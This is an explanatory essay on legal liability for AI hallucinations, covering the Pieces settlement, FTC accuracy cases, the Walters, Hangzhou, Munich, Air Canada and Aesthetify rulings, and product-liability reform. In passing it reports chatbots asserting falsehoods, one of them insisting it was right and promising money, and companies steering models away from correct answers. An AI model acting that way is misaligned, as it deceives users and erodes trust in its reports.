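Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 severe errors in a million summaries. The company later advertised a rate below 1 per 100,000, which allows only ten. A hospital could not tell from the figures whether the software had improved, the company had narrowed its definition of "severe", or someone had misplaced a percentage sign. The 2023 announcement also gives the rate as "<.001", which is 0.1% if read as a proportion but 1 per 100,000 if read as a percentage.

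Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, according to Healthcare Dive. That equals 1 per 100,000, so hospitals needed definitions to know how the second rate differed from the first.

At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, investigated the company and announced a settlement in September 2024. In the press release, he said the investigation had "found" deceptive claims. The settlement, as quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, is worded more cautiously. It calls the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleges that the claims "may have violated" the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

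Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. In its statement, reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that the press release mentions safety although the settlement does not. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations by severity. No court decided whether the rate was accurate.

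The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written undertaking that needs a district court's approval. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section allows the state to make repayment to customers a condition. The Act also allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review, but Pieces paid nothing.

The terms last five years, although Pieces can ask to end them after one. If the company uses accuracy metrics in its marketing, it must disclose what each one means and how it calculated the result, or have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. It must also tell current and future customers about known limitations and harmful uses of its products, notify its directors and employees of the settlement, and accept monitoring.

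### What evidence would have supported the figure?

A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selects summaries at random and has a second AI compare them with the medical records. The second AI flags any summary that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged summaries and corrects the errors. If physicians read only the flagged summaries, the count leaves out any error that the second AI misses.

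By the rule of three, supporting the 2023 rate would require only 3,000 summaries without a severe error. The later rate would require 300,000, or more if the second AI missed some severe errors. Pieces had enough summaries to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* puts the total at more than 5.4 million. A hospital would need to know how many of them the company had checked and how often the second AI missed an error. The company could measure that miss rate by planting errors in summaries.

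Supporting a rate this low takes far more evidence than casting doubt on it. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000, the chance of two or more severe errors in 10,000 summaries would be only 0.5%. A hospital that confirmed two in an ordinary month would have good reason to doubt the figure, provided it used the company's definition of "severe".

### What counts as severe?

A published error rate could be true and still mislead because of how the company defines a "severe" error. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations, and that 44% of those hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. That is about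 one hallucination in every 68 sentences, and one that could have affected diagnosis or care in every 155. To bring the rate down to 1 per 100,000 sentences, a company would need a definition of "severe" that counted only one in 1,470 of the hallucinations.

The experiments do not show that Pieces' figure was false, because its software may be far better than any of the 18 set-ups they covered. But if a company counted an error as severe only when it had injured a patient, a tenfold overdose that a nurse noticed in time would not count. The published rate could be accurate, yet a hospital that took "severe" to mean "dangerous" would be badly misled.

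Abridge, which also sells software for clinical notes, publishes a more useful definition. It classes an unsupported claim as major if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, the claim would probably worsen care or had a real chance of causing substantial harm. The overdose counts as major under this definition, even though the nurse caught it. A supplier whose physicians correct errors before it publishes its rate should also state whether it counted the errors before or after correction.

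### What would the clinics have to prove?

Suppose the developer tells the clinics that fewer than 1% of the model's drafts contain a material error. The clinics buy the model, check 300 drafts and find errors in nine, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%, which excludes the developer's figure. Civil courts generally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, so this is useful evidence. The developer would probably reply that the clinics' instructions or records caused the errors. The clinics could answer that by repeating the developer's test under its original conditions.

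What else they must prove depends on the claim.

| Claim | Falsity | Reliance | Loss | Developer's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices, brought by a regulator | The claim was misleading or, in FTC cases, lacked evidence | It was likely to influence customers | Not needed for an order to stop | Not needed |
| Express warranty | The model falls short of the promised figure | The figure formed part of the bargain | Cost of the shortfall | Not needed |
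| Negligent misrepresentation | The statement was false | It helped persuade the clinics to sign | Loss from relying on it | Lack of reasonable care |
| Fraud | The statement was false | It helped persuade the clinics to sign | Loss from relying on it | Knowledge or recklessness |

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on deceptive practices, and customers cannot sue under it. Many states have their own laws that let customers sue, with limits. In Texas, a business with assets of $25 million or more does not count as a consumer under the state's law, so a large hospital group would depend on the attorney general to enforce it. A small clinic could sue if it had relied on the false claim and lost money as a result.

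A warranty claim is simpler if the figure is in the contract. Pieces Technologies announced in 2023 that it "contractually guarantees" its low hallucination rate through a programme called SafeRead. A hospital with such a guarantee would have to prove its resulting losses and that the rate, as defined in the contract, exceeded the guaranteed one, but it would not have to prove carelessness. A claim based on a figure on a website is less certain to succeed. American law can treat a factual statement about goods as a warranty if it formed part of the bargain, but courts differ on whether online software counts as goods. A clause stating that the written contract is the whole agreement may also prevent the buyer from relying on earlier sales statements.

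To be liable for negligent misrepresentation, the developer must have stated a fact. An error rate "below 1%" is specific enough, but "highly accurate" is probably too vague. In most American states, the clinics would have to show that the developer was careless about the figure and that they were justified in relying on it. England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 is more favorable to customers. Once the clinics showed that a false statement had led them to sign, the developer would have to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the figure up to the time they signed. An English contract can limit this liability only if the limit is reasonable.

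Under English law, a literally true statement can also be a misrepresentation if what it omits makes it misleading. This could apply to a published rate of "severe" errors if the developer doesn't disclose that it defines "severe" in an unusual way. A statement can also become false before the contract is signed. If the developer quotes a correct rate in March and learns in May that an update has tripled it, the developer must correct the figure before the clinics sign in June.

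In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. A developer that tested its model badly but honestly believed the result would not be liable for fraud. The clinics would need evidence such as an internal message showing that sales staff quoted 1% after seeing a result of 3%, and such messages are hard to get without a lawsuit. If they proved fraud, the usual cap on damages would not protect the developer, because an English contract cannot exclude a company's liability for its own fraud in persuading the other side to sign.

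Damages for breach of warranty and misrepresentation are also calculated differently. Under the earlier cost formula, if staff catch 70% of errors, and leaving aside the rare large claims, the promised 1% error rate would cost the clinics €600 a month, while the actual 3% rate costs €1,800. For breach of warranty, they could claim the €1,200 difference, because damages put them where they would be if the promise had been true. For misrepresentation, damages put them where they would be if they had never relied on the figure. If they would otherwise have bought a rival model at the same price with a 2% error rate, errors would have cost them €1,200 a month anyway, so they could claim only €600.

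### FTC cases on accuracy claims

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over deceptive claims about AI. Seven of the last eight involved marketing to other businesses, so the agency protects businesses as well as ordinary consumers.

The case closest to a published test result is the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint, students in Norway had trained the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic and non-academic text and published both sets of results. Workado allegedly quoted the academic result to customers who mostly checked marketing copy, and ran no tests of its own on such text. On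 non-academic text, the students' best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written material.

So the students had disclosed the weakness, and the company that built on their model ignored it. The clinics' developer found errors in 1.2% of drafts replying to invented messages. The clinics would take a similar risk if they used that result to advertise their assistant as "98.8% accurate".

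Workado settled in 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's order bars it for 20 years from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes them. It must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected uses, and records of how it kept test data out of training. It must also keep results and complaints that contradict its claims. A developer with records like these would be well placed to show that it had taken reasonable care over a published error rate.

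Customers gained less, since Workado had to email them about the settlement but they have no right to see the file. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence online. The final order refers to a provision on public statements but does not include that duty. Two advocacy groups asked the agency to also require independent testing, but it declined because it considered the existing terms adequate.

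Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026) describes a 2024 settlement that gave certain schools 60 days to cancel their contracts with Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners. Evolv made no payment and admitted nothing. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over allegations that it had never tested its "robot lawyer" against a human lawyer's work.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also lists some marketing materials, which could include published test results. A subpoena only demands information, and the FTC has not found that either company broke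 the law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the same month, but their claims are still allegations.

### Will developers publish fewer figures?

A developer that publishes no error rate cannot be sued over a false one, and the settlements still allow companies to publish none. Pieces has to define its accuracy metrics only if it uses them in marketing, so it could comply by dropping them, though it would still have to tell customers about known limitations. Workado could stop making accuracy claims. It is hard to establish whether fear of liability has already stopped developers from publishing figures. When Google declined to give a hallucination rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash, it could have been following legal advice, hiding a bad result or without a good figure to give.

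Developers also take some risk when they replace numbers with vague praise. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that steer a model away from correct answers without telling users. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the agency cites AI companies' marketing as evidence that they promise the most reliable answer possible. The proposal suggests that a company can promise accuracy without publishing a percentage, though it is not aimed at ordinary hallucinations.

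A defined and dated figure is safer mainly because it is a narrower claim. "An error rate below 1 per 100,000" sounds like a prediction for every hospital, while "Two clinicians found material errors in 18 of 1,500 drafts from the September version" describes a past test. To challenge the second statement, a customer would have to show that the test did not happen as described or that the wording was misleading in some other way. The qualifications must appear next to the figure. A sales page that announces 98.8% accuracy could still mislead if the conditions are on page 212 of a system card.

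Publishing even a careful error rate carries more risk of a misrepresentation claim than publishing none, so some developers will prefer not to publish one unless customers insist. The clinics could make it easier for their developer to agree by asking for a narrower warranty, which would promise that the test record is accurate and complete but not that the clinics will see the same 1.2% error rate. The developer could verify the record before signing, and it would not be in breach merely because real patients write more confusing messages than the nurses who wrote the test messages.

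## Does warning about errors protect the developer?

A developer that won't promise an error rate can still warn that its model makes mistakes. Such a warning takes almost no effort, and the same one works for every customer. Since 2025, courts in three countries have considered how far warnings, or users' ability to check the output, protect a company whose model produced a falsehood. The companies won in the United States and China and lost in Germany, partly because the claimants asked for different things.

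### Walters v. OpenAI

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The court gave three grounds, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as a statement of "actual facts". Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

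The second ground was that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a model it knew would hallucinate. The court answered that this argument would make OpenAI liable for any mistake, however careful it was, which is strict liability rather than negligence. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's finding that Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He also did not challenge an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Finally, Walters admitted that the false statement had caused him no loss.

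OpenAI might therefore have won without the warnings. The ruling is a weak guide to cases where someone believes a false statement, acts on it and falls ill. The clinics' patient has probably never seen the developer's warning, and she would be suing over harm to her health rather than her reputation.

An article from the think tank AEI argues that the outcome encourages companies to disclose their products' problems. This effect may be limited, because OpenAI benefited from warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the court's reasoning did not depend on how often ChatGPT invents accusations.

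The finding on fault also has a weakness, because, as Eric Goldman's blog points out, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts then use to judge it. American negligence law doesn't always accept common practice as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

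### The Hangzhou ruling

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot app about a college. The app described a campus incorrectly, insisted that it was right, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When Liang showed it the college's admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026).

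The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, while other accounts date it to January 2026. The court held that software has no legal personality, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. It also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault.

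According to an article on Mondaq, the court recognised three duties. Providers must keep clearly illegal content out of their answers, and courts will generally presume fault if they fail. They must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and take reasonable measures to improve accuracy, though they don't have to ensure that each answer is correct. The company had used measures common in the industry and had warned its users. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026) reports that neither side appealed, so the ruling is final.

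The duty to warn is stricter in areas such as health, so a notice that was adequate for a question about a college campus might be inadequate for one about a blood thinner.

### The Munich ruling against Google

When someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop in January 2026, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, then answered "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and unrelated companies. The first source Google displayed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

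The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). The order was interim and awarded no damages, and the publishers did not have to prove fault. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it evaluated the search results in new words and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

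Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to check a false statement does not normally excuse it. It added that nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Because the court mentioned the missing sign, a company with a prominent warning has some room to argue for a different result, but the court's main reasons would still apply.

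The court also considered whether Google's duty to check should begin only after a complaint. It didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the overview was.

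Google plans to appeal and describes the case as one about "specific and narrow errors", according to Foo (2026), in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (2026) predicts that Google will cite a Berlin decision of 1 June. The Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trade mark claim over AI Overviews that pointed users to cheaper imitations. But SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the Berlin and Munich rulings are compatible. The Berlin overview stayed close to the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. The Munich overview contained an invented connection, so the Munich ruling is the better guide to hallucinations.

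In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) welcomes the Munich decision, arguing that Google would be liable if it had hired people to write the summaries. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews and calculates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That total is too high unless every Google search produces an overview. Even so, a 10% error rate is far higher than most people would expect from a reference work.

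| | Georgia | Hangzhou | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant wanted | Damages for defamation | 9,999 yuan for misleading information | An order to stop false claims |
| Need to prove fault | Yes | Yes | No |
| Role of warnings or checking | Helped show that the reader would not believe the reply | Prominent warnings met one of the company's duties | Users' ability to check was no excuse |
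| Role of accuracy measures | Unchallenged evidence of care | Common industry measures were enough | Google had not checked the text against its sources, even after the complaint |
| Status | Trial court ruling | Final | Google plans to appeal |

All three companies offered their own models directly to the public. The clinics' developer supplies its model to another business, whose clinicians review the drafts. American courts have dealt with warnings in similar supply chains for decades, mostly in cases about drugs, chemicals and machinery.

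### What an adequate warning contains

Failure-to-warn law differs between American states, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts. It treats a product as defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the lack of one makes the product not reasonably safe. Courts have not settled whether a language model counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas in its output. If a court refuses to treat a model as a product, a claimant can still argue that the developer negligently failed to warn.

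An adequate warning identifies the danger, conveys how serious it is, explains how to avoid it if possible, and reaches someone who can act on it. A general reference to the danger may not be enough. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), the maker of a contraceptive pill warned of potentially fatal blood clots but did not use the word "stroke". Massachusetts' highest court upheld a jury's finding that the warning was inadequate.

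A warning can also be inadequate if it gives a figure that understates the risk. In *McNeil v. Wyeth* (2006), the label on a stomach drug listed the risk of certain movement disorders as about 1 in 500. A federal appeals court let a long-term user's claim go to a jury because there was evidence that the risk was much higher with long-term use.

Suppose the clinics' developer had kept its test results private and warned only that the model "may make mistakes". The test found errors in 18 of 1,500 drafts. Suppose also that 150 of the drafts were based on patient records with two medication lists, and that nine of the errors were in those drafts. The error rate would be 6% for those drafts and 0.7% for the rest.

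At those rates, the clinics' 10,000 monthly drafts would contain about 120 errors, half of them in only 1,000 drafts. If the developer disclosed the pattern, the clinics could check those 1,000 line by line, but with only the general warning, they would not know which drafts to check.

A warning that the system "may make mistakes" seems inadequate when the developer knows which mistakes are common and the deployer could act on that knowledge, though none of the three rulings decided this question. The developer could object that an error rate from its own test may not hold at the clinics, and that a long list of warnings makes each one easier to ignore. These are good reasons to leave some benchmark scores out of a warning, but much weaker reasons to leave out a dangerous pattern that the developer has measured on the same kind of task.

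The patient would also have to show that a better warning would have prevented her injury. Some states help claimants by presuming that people follow adequate warnings. The developer could try to rebut that presumption, for example with evidence that the clinics had ignored its earlier warnings and would have approved the faulty draft anyway.

### When telling the clinics is enough

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug company usually meets its duty to warn about a prescription medicine by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe it. The clinics' developer could argue by analogy that it needs to warn only the clinics, because a clinician approves each draft.

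The analogy is strongest when the clinician receives useful information and has time to apply it. A doctor prescribing a drug can weigh a known side effect against the patient's history, but a clinician approving an assistant's draft must work out whether that draft is wrong, often in a few seconds. If the developer gave its warning to the clinics' purchasing department, the clinician may never have seen it.

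For products such as industrial chemicals, courts apply a similar rule to expert buyers. Under the version California's Supreme Court set out in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to one that already knows the danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who will use the product.

The supplier in that case had sold a particularly dangerous kind of asbestos to a large manufacturer. The manufacturer knew that asbestos was dangerous, but the evidence did not establish that it knew this kind was more dangerous, so this defence failed. The clinics are in a similar position if they know that language models hallucinate but don't know that this one confuses doses when a record contains two medication lists.

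The developer has no practical way to warn the clinics' patients directly, because it doesn't know who they are. This favours a rule that lets it rely on the clinics, provided it gives them what they need to protect patients.

### When a warning doesn't excuse the design

A developer may be able to remove a danger instead of warning about it. Under the Restatement, a warning doesn't make up for an unsafe design if a reasonable, safer design was available. One reason is that even careful people overlook or forget warnings.

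In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld a finding that the design was defective, because there was evidence that competitors used a safer design that would have prevented the explosion.

Suppose the clinics' developer has tested a setting that pauses the model and requests a clinician's input whenever two medication lists disagree. The setting reduces errors on those records from 6% to 1%, costs little, and rarely interrupts anyone unnecessarily. If the developer leaves the setting out and tells clinicians to be careful instead, the warning may not protect the developer. Given the results of Biro and colleagues' simulation, a developer could hardly assume that careful review would catch the remaining errors.

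The claimant has to show that a safer alternative design was practical and would have prevented or reduced the harm. This is hard when a change reduces one danger and increases another. A model that declines every question about medicines would never invent a dose, but it might leave patients without urgent advice. The claimant also can't propose a language model that never hallucinates as the alternative, because nobody has built one.

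### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new EU Directive doesn't require a patient to prove that anybody was careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Directive covers software even when customers use it over the internet, and providers of AI systems, as defined in the AI Act, count as manufacturers.

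The model behind the clinics' assistant would probably count as a component. The maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and makes the finished product defective. The clinics could also be liable, because the Directive treats organisations that develop a product for their own use as manufacturers. The patient could claim her full loss from either the developer or the clinics. The developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the assistant's design, for example if the clinics' software removed the dates from both medication lists before passing them to the model.

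A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions and warnings, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its users and its cybersecurity, among other things. But the Directive's introductory text states that warnings cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer can't avoid liability just by listing everything that might go wrong.

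The Directive does not set an acceptable error rate. A developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect drafts from a tool whose output a clinician must approve. The patient could answer that people are entitled to expect a system for medical messages not to garble doses in one in 17 drafts when a record contains two lists. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give the clinician's review. The low rates at which reviewers caught errors in studies like Biro and colleagues' would support the patient.

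Two provisions are also relevant to red teaming and updates. If someone exploits a weakness in the software, that person's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, which could help a patient harmed by a forged letter. If an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control caused the defect, the manufacturer can't use the defense that the defect arose after the sale.

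### Court-ordered disclosure and presumptions

The patient will rarely have the developer's test results. If she presents facts and evidence, such as the faulty draft and her medical records, that make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The developer can likewise ask for relevant evidence from her.

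If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The developer can rebut the presumption with other evidence. The patient must also prove that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, although the court will presume the causal link if the harm is typical of the defect. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she has to prove is likely.

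These rules would have helped the plaintiff in a case like Walters if the claim had concerned an injury in the EU. OpenAI's expert described the company's precautions, and Walters offered nothing in reply. A patient with access to the developer's test records could give them to her own expert, who might find that the precautions had never covered medication questions.

### What the Directive doesn't cover

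Suppose the clinics' assistant drafts the wrong dose, a clinician approves it, and the patient spends three days in hospital. The patient can claim for the injury and the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. The Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data that isn't used professionally.

Another patient receives a draft that wrongly advises a private blood test, and pays €300 for the test. The test does no harm, so the loss is purely financial and the Directive gives the patient no claim.

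The clinics then spend €25,000 rechecking a month of replies. They can't recover that money under the Directive either, so they would need a claim in contract or misrepresentation. But if they had compensated the first patient, they could seek a contribution from the developer under national law, provided the developer was also liable for her injury.

### Test records as evidence of care and knowledge

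The developer's October test could help either side in court. The developer had two outside clinicians read 1,500 drafts, which is evidence that it took care. The result is evidence that the developer knew by 16 October that records with two medication lists caused errors.

The developer's response to the result will probably matter most. If it published the result on 2 November, told the clinics and started work on a fix, the record supports its defence. If it did nothing and a patient received a wrong dose in January, her lawyers could use the same record to show that the developer had known of the danger for about three months. In the United States, evidence that a company knowingly ignored a serious danger can also lead to punitive damages.

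Complaints can also prove knowledge. Google's online form recorded when the Munich publishers reported the false overview. A separate Mondaq article on American defamation claims advises claimants to look for repeated errors, earlier notice to the company and failure to correct the errors. Walters was a hard case for the claimant partly because it concerned a single reply, which its reader soon recognised as false.

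A developer that avoids testing may still be liable. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer should have known as well as what this one knew. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer can generally defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would not cover a fault that appears in 1,500 ordinary test messages, whether or not the developer had run the test.

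In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a fix made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective or needed a warning. This rule doesn't exclude test results from before the injury. The Mondaq article on the Hangzhou ruling recommends that companies keep incident logs and every version of their warnings, so that they can prove what they did and when.

### The Law Commission's proposals

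The EU Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines products mainly as goods. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed extending the Act to software and AI systems. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and a final report should follow in late 2027. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

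The proposals resemble the Directive in many ways. One difference, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), is that the Commission would leave out the connected digital services that the Directive includes. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law To Cover Harms* (2026) reports that the Commission also asks whether AI models, as well as finished systems, should count as products. The answer would affect whether the patient could sue the model's developer directly.

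The Commission would keep the existing test, based on the safety people are entitled to expect, but add seven principles for applying it. A product would be defective if it satisfied any one of them. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) lists the principles, and several are directly relevant to warnings about language models.

| Proposed ground for finding a defect | How it might apply to the clinics' assistant |
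|---|---|
| People had too little information to decide whether to accept the risk | The developer warned of "mistakes" but not of wrong doses |
| The product lacked adequate instructions for avoiding the risk | The developer didn't advise checking records with two medication lists |
| A warning failed to convey the risk clearly and accurately, or played it down | "May make mistakes" stood in for a measured 6% error rate |
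| The maker could reasonably have removed or reduced the risk without compromising the benefits | The developer left out a setting that flags conflicting lists |
| Other available products offered comparable or greater benefits with materially less risk | A rival model made far fewer dose errors on the same messages |

Comparative tests could become important evidence under the last of these grounds. The parties would argue about whether the two models were compared on the same test at the same settings, and whether the safer model was as useful. A model that made few errors because it seldom answered might not offer comparable benefits.

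Mondaq doubts that the principles could operate as alternatives without undermining the existing test. The concern is fair, because a court might find one principle satisfied and still consider the product as safe as people were entitled to expect. The list would at least give developers a better idea of what their warnings should cover.

The Commission also proposes a different solution for claims that are exceptionally hard to prove. The defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% of the claim, or try to disprove a presumed defect. On a €20,000 claim, a developer that didn't want to argue about how its model works could accept the defect, and damages would start at €10,000, although the court could adjust the amount.

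### Proposed duties of warning and truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue for a broader duty in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning plausible output that contains errors, misleading references or no sign of uncertainty. Much of the harm, such as a loss of reliable common knowledge, is gradual and shared across society, so no single victim may have a claim. Existing European duties to tell the truth apply mostly to particular professions, institutions and platforms. Wachter and colleagues would require developers to reduce careless speech and to involve the public in deciding how their models should handle truth.

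Such a duty would cover harms that a warning does little to prevent. But courts or regulators would need to decide what counts as true where experts disagree. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, they would also need to know which steps were reasonable, which Walters' evidence did not show. Developers might also respond by making their models decline difficult questions.

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh argues that a general disclaimer shouldn't protect an AI company from liability for defamatory output, and that the company could be liable if it fails to block a specific falsehood after someone reports it. He adds that the company might also be negligent if it doesn't install reasonable safeguards, such as a check that quotations exist. The Georgia court gave disclaimers more weight than Volokh would, while the Munich court's remarks on complaints are close to his position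 on reported falsehoods.

A duty to warn of hallucinations would be easier to enforce than a duty of truth, because a court could compare the warning with what the developer knew. The Hangzhou court requires the warning to be prominent but doesn't require it to give an error rate. The clinics would be helped more if developers had to pass on the serious error patterns they had measured, with the task, sample size and settings. Even this would do little for the patient if nobody changed the assistant or checked the drafts, so a duty to warn works best alongside a duty to fix dangers that the developer can reasonably remove.

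A limited duty of truth might also be workable for the assistant. A court could find that a draft misstated the dose in the patient's record without settling a medical controversy. It could ask whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to keep the model's output faithful to the documents it received, and judge those steps against the developer's own tests.

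## Is the deployer liable once it has been told of the risk?

A deployer can be liable for its assistant's mistakes even if nobody warned it about them. If the developer disclosed the risk, the deployer will find it harder to defend having done nothing and easier to defend sensible precautions that failed.

### Businesses that had to answer for their chatbots

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after the journey. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada relied on that link when it refused a refund.

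In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02.

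The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The decision therefore offers little guidance on how much testing reasonable care would have required.

A German case from May 2026 is closer to the clinics' situation. The chatbot of Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, told a website visitor that the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. According to the judgment, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages, which were accurate.

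The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the answers as the company's own conduct because the company had enough control over the chatbot. The evidence of control was that the false answers stopped once Aesthetify had an instruction and a keyword filter added after the complaint. The consumer association did not seek damages. The judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

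DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. That slightly overstates Moffatt, where the tribunal found a lack of care. A company with good test records might have done better. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision by June 2026.

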